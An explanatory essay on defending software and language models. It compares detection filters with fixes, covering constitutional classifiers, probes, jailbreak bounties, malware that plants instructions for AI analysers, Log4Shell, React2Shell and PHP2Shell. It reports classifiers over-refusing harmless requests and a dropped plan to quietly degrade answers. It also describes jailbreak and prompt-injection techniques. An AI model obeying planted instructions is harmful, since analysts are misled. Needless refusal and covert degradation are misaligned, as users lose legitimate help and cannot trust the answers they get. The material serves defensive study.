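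A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and answers for every category in the rules. Other programs translated and paraphrased them, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. These changes preserved the meaning, so each new version kept the original's label. The researchers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful one partway through.

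This is adversarial training with paraphrases instead of edited programs. It covers far more wordings than anyone could list, and developers can extend it to a new topic by changing the rules and generating more examples. But like any adversarial training, it protects mainly against the kinds of rewriting in its examples.

### What the first tests measured

Anthropic tested the method on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

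People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so this result doesn't show that the later version, with its low refusal rate, is as hard to jailbreak.

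A public test in February 2025 came closer to testing the improved system. By Anthropic's count, 339 serious participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The classifiers held for five days. Over the next two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Succeeding was easier than it would normally be, because participants got automatic feedback on how well each attempt had worked and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

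### A cheaper detector inside the model

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced some of the remaining failures to using separate classifiers for questions and answers. An answer in coded language can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't received the question, so they replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that receives both the question and the answer.

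The full classifier took 50% more compute to run, so a linear probe screened the traffic first. The probe takes the numbers that the guarded model produces while processing a conversation, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the formula for learned detectors, these numbers are the features *f*, and the weighted sum is the score *g*. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores then decided the result.

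The researchers invited people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
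| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the most convincing result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when measured against the first row of the table.

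The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But at the previous system's bypass rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two bypasses on average, so finding one is weak evidence of which system is stronger. Bounty hunters hadn't found a universal jailbreak for the previous system either, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

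Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues disguised graduate-level science questions in two ways, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. A malware author can usually edit a file without weakening the malware, but someone who disguises a question may get a wrong answer and be unable to tell. The researchers don't rely on this drop in accuracy for protection, because it varied so much between the two disguises that an attacker could probably find a less damaging one.

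### Results from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to police because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with full language models instructed to classify each request. The first two columns of figures show false alarms and the last three show missed attacks.

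| Detector | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Legitimate security questions flagged | Attack requests missed | The same requests, altered by known jailbreaks | Attack requests rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
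| Probe that looks for the most suspicious short passage | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The known jailbreaks defeated the simple probe but made the requests easier for the last one to recognise. Averaging probably explains much of this, because extra text dilutes the signal from the harmful part. The stories were harder for every detector in the table.

Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the doubtful ones gave slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

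OpenAI also uses classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, but its clearest recent figure is for how often the model itself refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Penligent reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, and that OpenAI blocked the specific ones it was told about.

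### Spending the false-positive budget

Developers can accept more false alarms if each one does less damage. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This inconveniences the user but does much less harm than an antivirus product deleting a system file. Anthropic therefore set the threshold so that the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is still likely to reach only harmless material.

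Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Outside testers made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal one.

The margin was wide enough to be a little absurd. A writer for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered the switch, which leaves room for up to one session in twenty that did. (The 0.05% for the earlier system counts individual requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

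Later changes made the cybersecurity safeguards stricter and the biology safeguards looser. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary programming work more often. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of switches by about 85%. Students and people with everyday health questions benefited most, since the classifier still blocks professional research in fields such as virology.

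### When the defender can see the attempts

An attacker can test edited files on an offline copy of an antivirus product without the vendor finding out. But every attempt against a language model hosted by its developer passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can keep a record, investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and close them.

If a developer closed each account after 50 blocked attempts, then 198,000 attempts, the number it took to find one serious bypass in Cunningham and colleagues' test, would use up nearly 4,000 accounts. This overstates the protection somewhat. Skilled attackers learn from each failure, some attempts don't trigger an alarm, and once somebody has published a jailbreak, the next person may need only one account. Logging helps there too, since it gives the developer examples for retraining. (None of this works for models that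 people download and run themselves.)

OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so the same question can get an answer for one user and a refusal for another. Byte signatures contain no information about the user.

A developer can also hide the boundary. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers quietly worse when a request seemed aimed at developing rival models. Without a visible refusal, users would find the boundary harder to locate. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the answers, and Anthropic dropped the plan within days. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company conceded that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", but called the hidden ones the wrong trade-off.

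Reviewing conversations afterwards can tolerate more false alarms than blocking them immediately. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and a priority score for how urgently a person should review it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with it rather than the share of all misuse caught. A 1% rate would also produce too many false alarms for people to read, so reviewers need the priority score to decide which conversations to read first.

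Some attacks are visible only across several conversations, because each request can look harmless by itself. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a monitoring system to business customers that checks for patterns across requests and passes suspicious cases to the customer's security staff.

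Even a complete record may not reveal what somebody intends. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. The research could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The proposed site was a military research institute, which made Anthropic more suspicious but didn't establish the requester's intent.

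### Files that contain text for the model

A language model can explain in plain words what a script does, and renaming the variables or rewording the comments needn't change its conclusion. Choosing a model isn't simple, though. Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and found no clear winner. More reasoning didn't reliably improve the analysis.

The file being examined can also contain sentences addressed to the model. A byte scanner checks them against its patterns like any other text, but a language model receives the file's contents together with the analyst's question and may follow an instruction in the file as if it came from the analyst. This is a form of prompt injection, a design flaw that nobody has fully fixed.

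Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Talos collected 84 real malware samples of this kind, from four families, between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family had a comment telling AI tools that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers, but the script had no code to generate them. At least four other people or groups copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts.

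In Talos's tests, the best of these techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is far too unreliable for an attacker to depend on, but it happens often enough that a defender can't safely let the model clear files alone. In an early attempt discovered by Check Point, another security company, the model flagged the file as malicious and even listed the planted instruction among its findings, according to The Tech Panda.

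Eighty-four samples are very few compared with the 500,000 malicious files that Kaspersky detects in a day, though Talos was looking for one rare trait and would not have found every case. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that of 405 samples that involved AI in any way, only 12 had appeared on customer computers that the company protects. Most of the rest were demonstrations or tests.

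Other planted text is meant to stop the analysis altogether. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that opens with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. A language model that reads the comment may refuse to continue, or a classifier that guards the model may block the request. In either case, a safeguard against weapons misuse helps conceal the spyware. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should allow users to take malware apart to study it, but this comment would set off a classifier for a different subject. An analysis tool should therefore treat a refusal as a missing verdict, not as a sign that the file is clean, and send the file to another detector.

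Fetterman argues that a scanner can always find planted instructions, because they have to be in plain text for the model to read them. A simple byte pattern would catch the nine copied comments, but a new wording would need a new pattern, or a classifier that recognises instructions in any wording. Deleting all comments before the model reads the code would remove some planted text, but an attacker can put the same words in a string that the program never uses. Fetterman recommends building tools that treat everything inside a sample as evidence. That would include any statement telling an AI system that the script is harmless, which a harmless script has little reason to contain.

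## Detecting attacks compared with fixing the flaw

Every detector described so far tries to recognise an attack. If the attack depends on a flaw, a programmer can repair the flaw instead, and the attack then fails no matter how its author has disguised it.

Let *T* be the set of inputs that trigger a flaw and *S* the set of inputs that a filter blocks. An attacker succeeds with any input that is in *T* but not in *S*, and the filter raises a false alarm on any harmless input in *S*. Adding a rule makes *S* larger and usually risks more false alarms. A correct fix makes *T* empty, so no input can exploit the flaw, whatever the filter blocks.

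The program determines *T*, so the attacker can't change it. Extra spaces, new variable names and other edits that preserve behaviour only replace one member of *T* with another. A correct fix empties *T*, but other flaws in the same program have their own sets. A careless fix can also leave part of *T* behind.

### An overlong name and an apostrophe

The web form in an earlier example had room for a twenty-letter name and crashed when somebody entered a longer one. Any of the 26^21 possible 21-letter names, about 5.2 × 10^29, triggers the flaw. Suppose the first crash came from someone who typed the letter A 21 times. The table compares three rules a defender might write afterwards.

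| Rule | Overlong names that still crash the form | Harmless names refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse that exact name | all the others | none |
| Refuse any name with ten As in a row | all those without ten As in a row | practically none |
| Refuse any name longer than twenty letters | none | none that the form could have handled |

The length check works because the flaw depends only on length. The check could go in the form itself or in a filter in front of it, but the form's programmer is better placed to get it right. If the form has room for 20 bytes, a filter that counts letters would pass a 20-letter name containing one ë, which is 21 bytes long in the usual encoding because ë needs two. The programmer can put the check beside the code that copies the name and measure exactly what that code will copy.

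Databases are harder to protect with a filter, because the same character can be innocent or harmful depending on how the program uses it. Suppose a shop's program looks up a customer's telephone number by pasting the name into a command in SQL, the usual database language. For a customer called O'Brien, the database receives this:

```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in "O'Brien" as the end of the name and can't parse the rest. O'Brien only gets an error message, but an attacker could put a database command after the apostrophe, which is called SQL injection.

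A filter in front of the program can't be certain whether an apostrophe is part of an attack. If it refuses all apostrophes, it blocks customers named O'Brien or D'Angelo. If it refuses an apostrophe only when a word from the database language follows, it blocks a customer who writes "I couldn't select a size", and an attacker can still look for wording that it misses.

A parameterised query avoids the guess. The program first sends the command with a placeholder:

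```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the name, which arrives as a separate value to compare with the names it holds. An apostrophe in the name therefore can't end any part of the command, so O'Brien gets the right number, and an attacker's command is treated as a name that matches no customer. But a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column, and one query that a programmer forgot to convert is enough to allow an attack.

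### Signatures that describe the flaw

A filter outside the program can also apply the missing check. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) proposed this in *Shield*, a Microsoft Research project. They wanted a filter that people would install sooner than a patch (a software update that repairs a flaw), because many administrators put off patches for fear of breaking a working system. The Slammer worm of January 2003, for example, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database server that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

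Someone who understands a flaw writes a shield for it by hand, describing which sequence of messages brings the program to the vulnerable point and which property of the next message would trigger the flaw. The shield for Slammer's flaw only had to check one type of message for a field that was too long. Even a complete rewrite of the worm would not have evaded that check, because a message with a shorter field would not have triggered the flaw.

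Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, defined the idea precisely and automated much of it. If *P* is the program and *c* is a safety condition, such as "never write past the twentieth place", then

*T* = {*x* : running *P* on *x* breaks *c*}.

The method follows one known exploit through the vulnerable program, collects the conditions on the input that led the program to the flaw, and turns those conditions into a signature. For the web form, the conditions would be that the request fills in the name field and that the name hasn't ended by the twentieth letter. The signature doesn't depend on which letters the name contains, because the program copies them without checking them.

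Brumley and colleagues considered three ways to write the result.

| Form of the signature | How the filter uses it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the relevant part of the program | runs it on the input and checks whether it breaks the condition | can be exact, but may be slow or never finish |
| A formula of conditions on the input | works out whether the input satisfies the formula | always finishes, but covers repeated steps only up to a fixed number |
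| A text pattern | searches the input for it | fast, but can't express every condition, such as two fields having to match |

An exact signature is hard to produce for other reasons too. A program may reach the same flaw by several routes, such as a registration form and an imported customer file, and one exploit reveals only one of them. No general method can find every route, for much the same reason that perfect virus detection is impossible. The filter may also lack information that the program has, such as its settings or how it handled the previous request.

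Filters can block attacks on some flaws much better than on others. Cloudflare filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. When developers disclosed a batch of flaws in the web software React and Next.js in May 2026, Cloudflare's *Changelog* reported that rules written for earlier flaws already covered one of the new ones, because those rules matched the underlying attack pattern. Cloudflare also said that its filter could not block several of the others.

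### Log4Shell and React2Shell

In December 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell was disclosed in Log4j, a Java library that many programs use to keep logs. Log4j replaced certain expressions in log messages with values it looked up, and one kind of lookup could fetch code from an attacker's computer and run it. Filters searched requests for the start of such an expression. But Log4j also resolved expressions inside other expressions, so attackers could split that text across nested expressions, and filter vendors had to keep adding rules.

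Apache, which publishes Log4j, told users to upgrade. Its first fix removed only part of *T*, and the next release removed lookups from log messages altogether. Log4j is embedded in so many other programs that the US Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

React2Shell, a flaw in React disclosed in December 2025, gives a better view of how filters perform. It allowed an outsider to run code on a web server with one specially written request. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, told other large hosting companies about the flaw, and they had filters in place before the announcement. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that the company's filter blocked over 6 million attempts in the following weeks, including 2.3 million in the busiest 24 hours.

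That number doesn't show how many attempts got through. A filter that stopped 99.9% of 6 million attempts would let about 6,000 through. Vercel therefore offered researchers up to $50,000 for each new way past its filter. The 116 participants submitted 156 reports and found 20 distinct techniques, for which Vercel paid $1 million. Vercel updated its rules 20 times in the first 48 hours, and its average time to respond to a report fell from two hours to thirty minutes.

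Two of the techniques repeat problems that byte patterns had decades earlier. In one, the researchers used a quirk of React to make the server decode the same text several times. A filter that decoded a fixed number of times would miss a request with one more layer of encoding, so Vercel changed the filter to keep decoding until nothing was left to decode. In the other, the researchers found a way to leave out one punctuation mark that the filter's pattern included.

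Vercel also added a defence inside the application that disabled the step React2Shell used to turn text into running code. It did this after a trial in which no legitimate application used that step. The defence doesn't depend on how a request is written, so it is much closer to a repair than to a filter. It covers 96% of Vercel's traffic and records any attack that reaches it. Vercel concludes from these records that the filter was highly effective. Vercel is judging its own product and doesn't say how many attacks it recorded, but the records are still better evidence than a count of blocked requests.

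Strengthening a filter can also harm ordinary users. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare tried to raise the amount of each request that its filter inspects to one megabyte for all customers. False positives surged, and it restored the old limits, which were 128 kilobytes for its largest customers and less for others.

None of these companies presented its filter as a substitute for the update. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) calls upgrading the only complete fix and acknowledges that people had bypassed the company's filter rules, and Next.js (2025) told users that there was no workaround. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, offered a filter rule as interim protection and told customers to update anyway. In October 2026, attackers were still trying React2Shell on every address they could find, which suggests that they expected some servers to still be unpatched.

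### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. When a request uses up its allotted memory, PHP abandons the request and cleans up. The first flaw is that the clean-up code treats data as complete even if PHP had only half built it when the memory ran out. The second lets leftovers from one request affect the next. In some set-ups, an attacker could use these flaws to run code on the server.

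Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by a company that also filters web traffic, points out that the attack has no fixed string for a filter to match, since it works by making a request fail at a precise moment. The request needed to do this depends on the server's memory and settings, so *T* differs from server to server.

People shared signatures anyway. One matched requests sent in pieces without a stated length, and another matched requests padded with a long run of one letter. When Fastly checked an hour of traffic to PHP pages, 98.6% of the matches for the first and 99.9% for the second were React2Shell attacks. Blocking them did no harm, but anyone who counted them as PHP2Shell would have badly overestimated the new threat. Fastly had more success with small constants that developers of attack tools had left in the requests their tools send. Those constants identify particular tools,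 though, and a developer can change them.

Cloudflare (2026) tried to get round the problem with rules that combined signals from the request and the server's response, and could stop exposed data from reaching the attacker. DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı* reports that the rules went live about nine hours before the public disclosure. Attackers were already altering their requests to get past the rules, and the number of attempts rose from thousands before the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours and soon to millions. On 27 October, Cloudflare (2026) also invited researchers to try to defeat the rules.

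PHP's *News Archive* (2026) told everyone to update immediately. For people who couldn't, it listed settings that would reduce the risk, such as a lower limit on request size, but warned that these blocked particular routes of attack and didn't make a server safe.

### How quickly the fixes spread

How quickly a website got the fix depended largely on who was responsible for installing it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) followed 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version on 22 October.

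| Who installs PHP updates | Sites fixed two days after the release | Sites fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company (five networks) | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each server (four cloud providers) | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The sample leaves out owners who updated on the first day, so overall patching was somewhat faster than this. Even so, the gap between the two groups is very large, and most of the cloud sites that stayed unpatched were already out of date before PHP2Shell.

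After nearly a week, the security company Censys found 11.2 million PHP services on the internet with a fixed version and 32.5 million with a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Over 60 million more didn't report their version. Owners had updated about 4.3 million services a day on 22 and 23 October, but IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that the daily number soon fell to about 346,000. More than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

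These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Some suppliers of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, add a fix to PHP without changing its version number, so Censys would count a repaired server as vulnerable.

The damage was limited, even though so many servers were unpatched. By 26 October, researchers' decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher documented 35 successful attacks on decoys that he had deliberately made easy to attack. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a few confirmed break-ins. More came to light later, including one on a network affiliated with the US government.

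Filters can't be credited with all of this, because attackers usually had to adapt the exploit to each target's exact version of PHP, which takes skill. No public count separates the servers that a filter protected from those that nobody managed to attack.

### What a filter can do that a fix can't

A filter can protect a server before a fix exists. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix was released. Updating was impossible then, so the only defences were to detect the attack, change some settings or disconnect the server.

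Installing a fix as soon as it is released isn't always wise. IPinfo notes that patching kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the US National Security Agency's internal network in November 2026. Fixes can also change how a program behaves. OVHcloud's *php2shell*, which describes how the French hosting company repaired PHP for more than 6 million websites, warns developers that a script that runs out of memory now stops without running its cleanup code. A filter gives an administrator a few days to test for such problems, and removing a bad filter rule is usually easier than undoing an update.

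Some systems have no ready-made fix. IT-Administrator reports that about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older, for which PHP made no official release with the fix. PHP published source code fixes for three of these versions, but someone has to build and install them. OVHcloud offers fifteen versions of PHP, eight of which had no official fix, so its engineers wrote their own, which few small companies could do.

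The alternative is to disconnect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline, and that CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for EU institutions, gave similar advice. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services went offline as a precaution, as did the website of Australia's cyber security agency, which carried the agency's guidance on PHP2Shell. An imperfect filter looks attractive by comparison because it still lets most visitors in.

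Detection can also reveal an attack, whereas installing an update doesn't show who used the flaw beforehand. Vercel's internal defence alerts its security staff whenever an attack gets past the filter. A filter alone can record an attempt but often not whether it succeeded. Fastly advises PHP users to check the server's own logs for crashes and unexpected outgoing connections. Vercel told customers whose servers had been online and unpatched to replace their passwords and other secrets after updating.

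Filters can create false confidence, though. The notes to *Free PHP2Shell scanner* (2026), a tool that checks servers for the flaw, explain that a filter may block the test. A clean result then shows only that the filter stopped one harmless probe. Security equipment can also have the flaw. From 30 October, attackers used PHP2Shell against gateways made by the security company Check Point, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

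### AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them

IPinfo counted more than 17,000 newly published software flaws in each of October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, says it now finds several a week in software where it used to find a few a year. The numbers rose because researchers are finding flaws that already existed, not because programs suddenly got worse.

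In the case of PHP2Shell, for example, a developer found signs of the first flaw in 2024 while fixing problems from an outside audit, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). The team considered several repairs, some of which would have broken other people's PHP extensions. They worried about releasing a wrong one and repeatedly put the work aside. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) adds that the organisation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

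On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif, working with an AI model, showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. PHP's developers then made the repair their top priority, but it still took 71 days. They use AI to check reports and group duplicates, while a person makes every decision and works on every patch. AI also gives them more reports to read. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) says that they published 15 flaws after July 2026 and dealt with over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In November they fixed another 18 flaws, including at least one that a security company had found with AI.

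AI can speed up attacks too. For Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a realistic website on an isolated system. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. The three models with downloadable weights failed, one after trying for more than 20 hours. The test used a single target, and a skilled person had already built the original exploit. Still, most cloud server owners in IPinfo's sample had not updated after two weeks, far longer than either successful model needed. The developers of those two models restrict and monitor their use for such work, but that protection would disappear if a downloadable model became as capable.

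AI helps defenders with parts of the repair. Vercel found it surprisingly useful for turning researchers' reports into automatic tests, and its coding agent can propose the necessary upgrade to a customer. But a fix is of little use if nobody installs it. The hosting companies in IPinfo's sample did so well because their customers didn't have to do anything. Extending that kind of automatic updating would probably help more than writing patches faster.

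### Attacks with no coding error to repair

The ILOVEYOU worm spread through features that worked as their designers intended, so it needed no programming mistake. Outlook opened attachments when users asked it to, Windows ran scripts, and scripts could send email. No patch could empty *T*, because it consisted of ordinary uses of these features by somebody with bad intentions.

In June 2000, Microsoft changed Outlook's defaults with an update that stopped users from opening attachments of types that can run as programs, including scripts like the ILOVEYOU worm. The update also made Outlook ask the user before another program could read the address book or send mail. Both rules still applied to the worm's many variants, which had new subject lines and altered spacing. But people could no longer email each other useful scripts in the ordinary way, and harmless programs that used the address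 book set off warnings.

Attackers switched to file types the rule didn't cover, such as compressed archives and office documents containing small programs called macros. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros by default in documents from the internet. ClickFix pages need no attachment, because they persuade visitors to run a command themselves. If someone is tricked, an organisation can still limit the damage by withholding administrator rights from ordinary accounts, or by using an allowlist to restrict what those accounts can run.

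Prompt injection, an attack on software built on language models, resembles SQL injection because in both cases a system treats data as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the NCSC argues that this resemblance leads people to expect a similar cure. A database can use a parameterised query, which sets the structure of a command before the data arrives. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the documents as data and train the model to ignore instructions in them. This makes attacks harder, but the model only learns a tendency to respect the marking, which nothing enforces. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never have a remedy as complete as the parameterised query.

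It recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do, especially after the model has read text from a stranger. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to another address. If the assistant can send email, its safety depends on the model ignoring that instruction every time. If the assistant can only display a summary, it can't forward anything, even if the model tries to obey. Just as many messages can mislead the model, but they can do less harm. The drawback is that the assistant can't reply to email either.

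*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that aims to keep more of the model's usefulness. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted emails and documents and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date, but can't take any actions. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before allowing an action. This is about as close as anyone has come to a parameterised query for language models, though the separation between instructions and data is built around the model instead of inside it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

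However, the text can still mislead the second model about the date, and in some applications the attacker only wants a wrong answer. For example, the instructions that Talos found in malware targeted the model's verdict on a file, and limiting the model's other actions doesn't protect that verdict.
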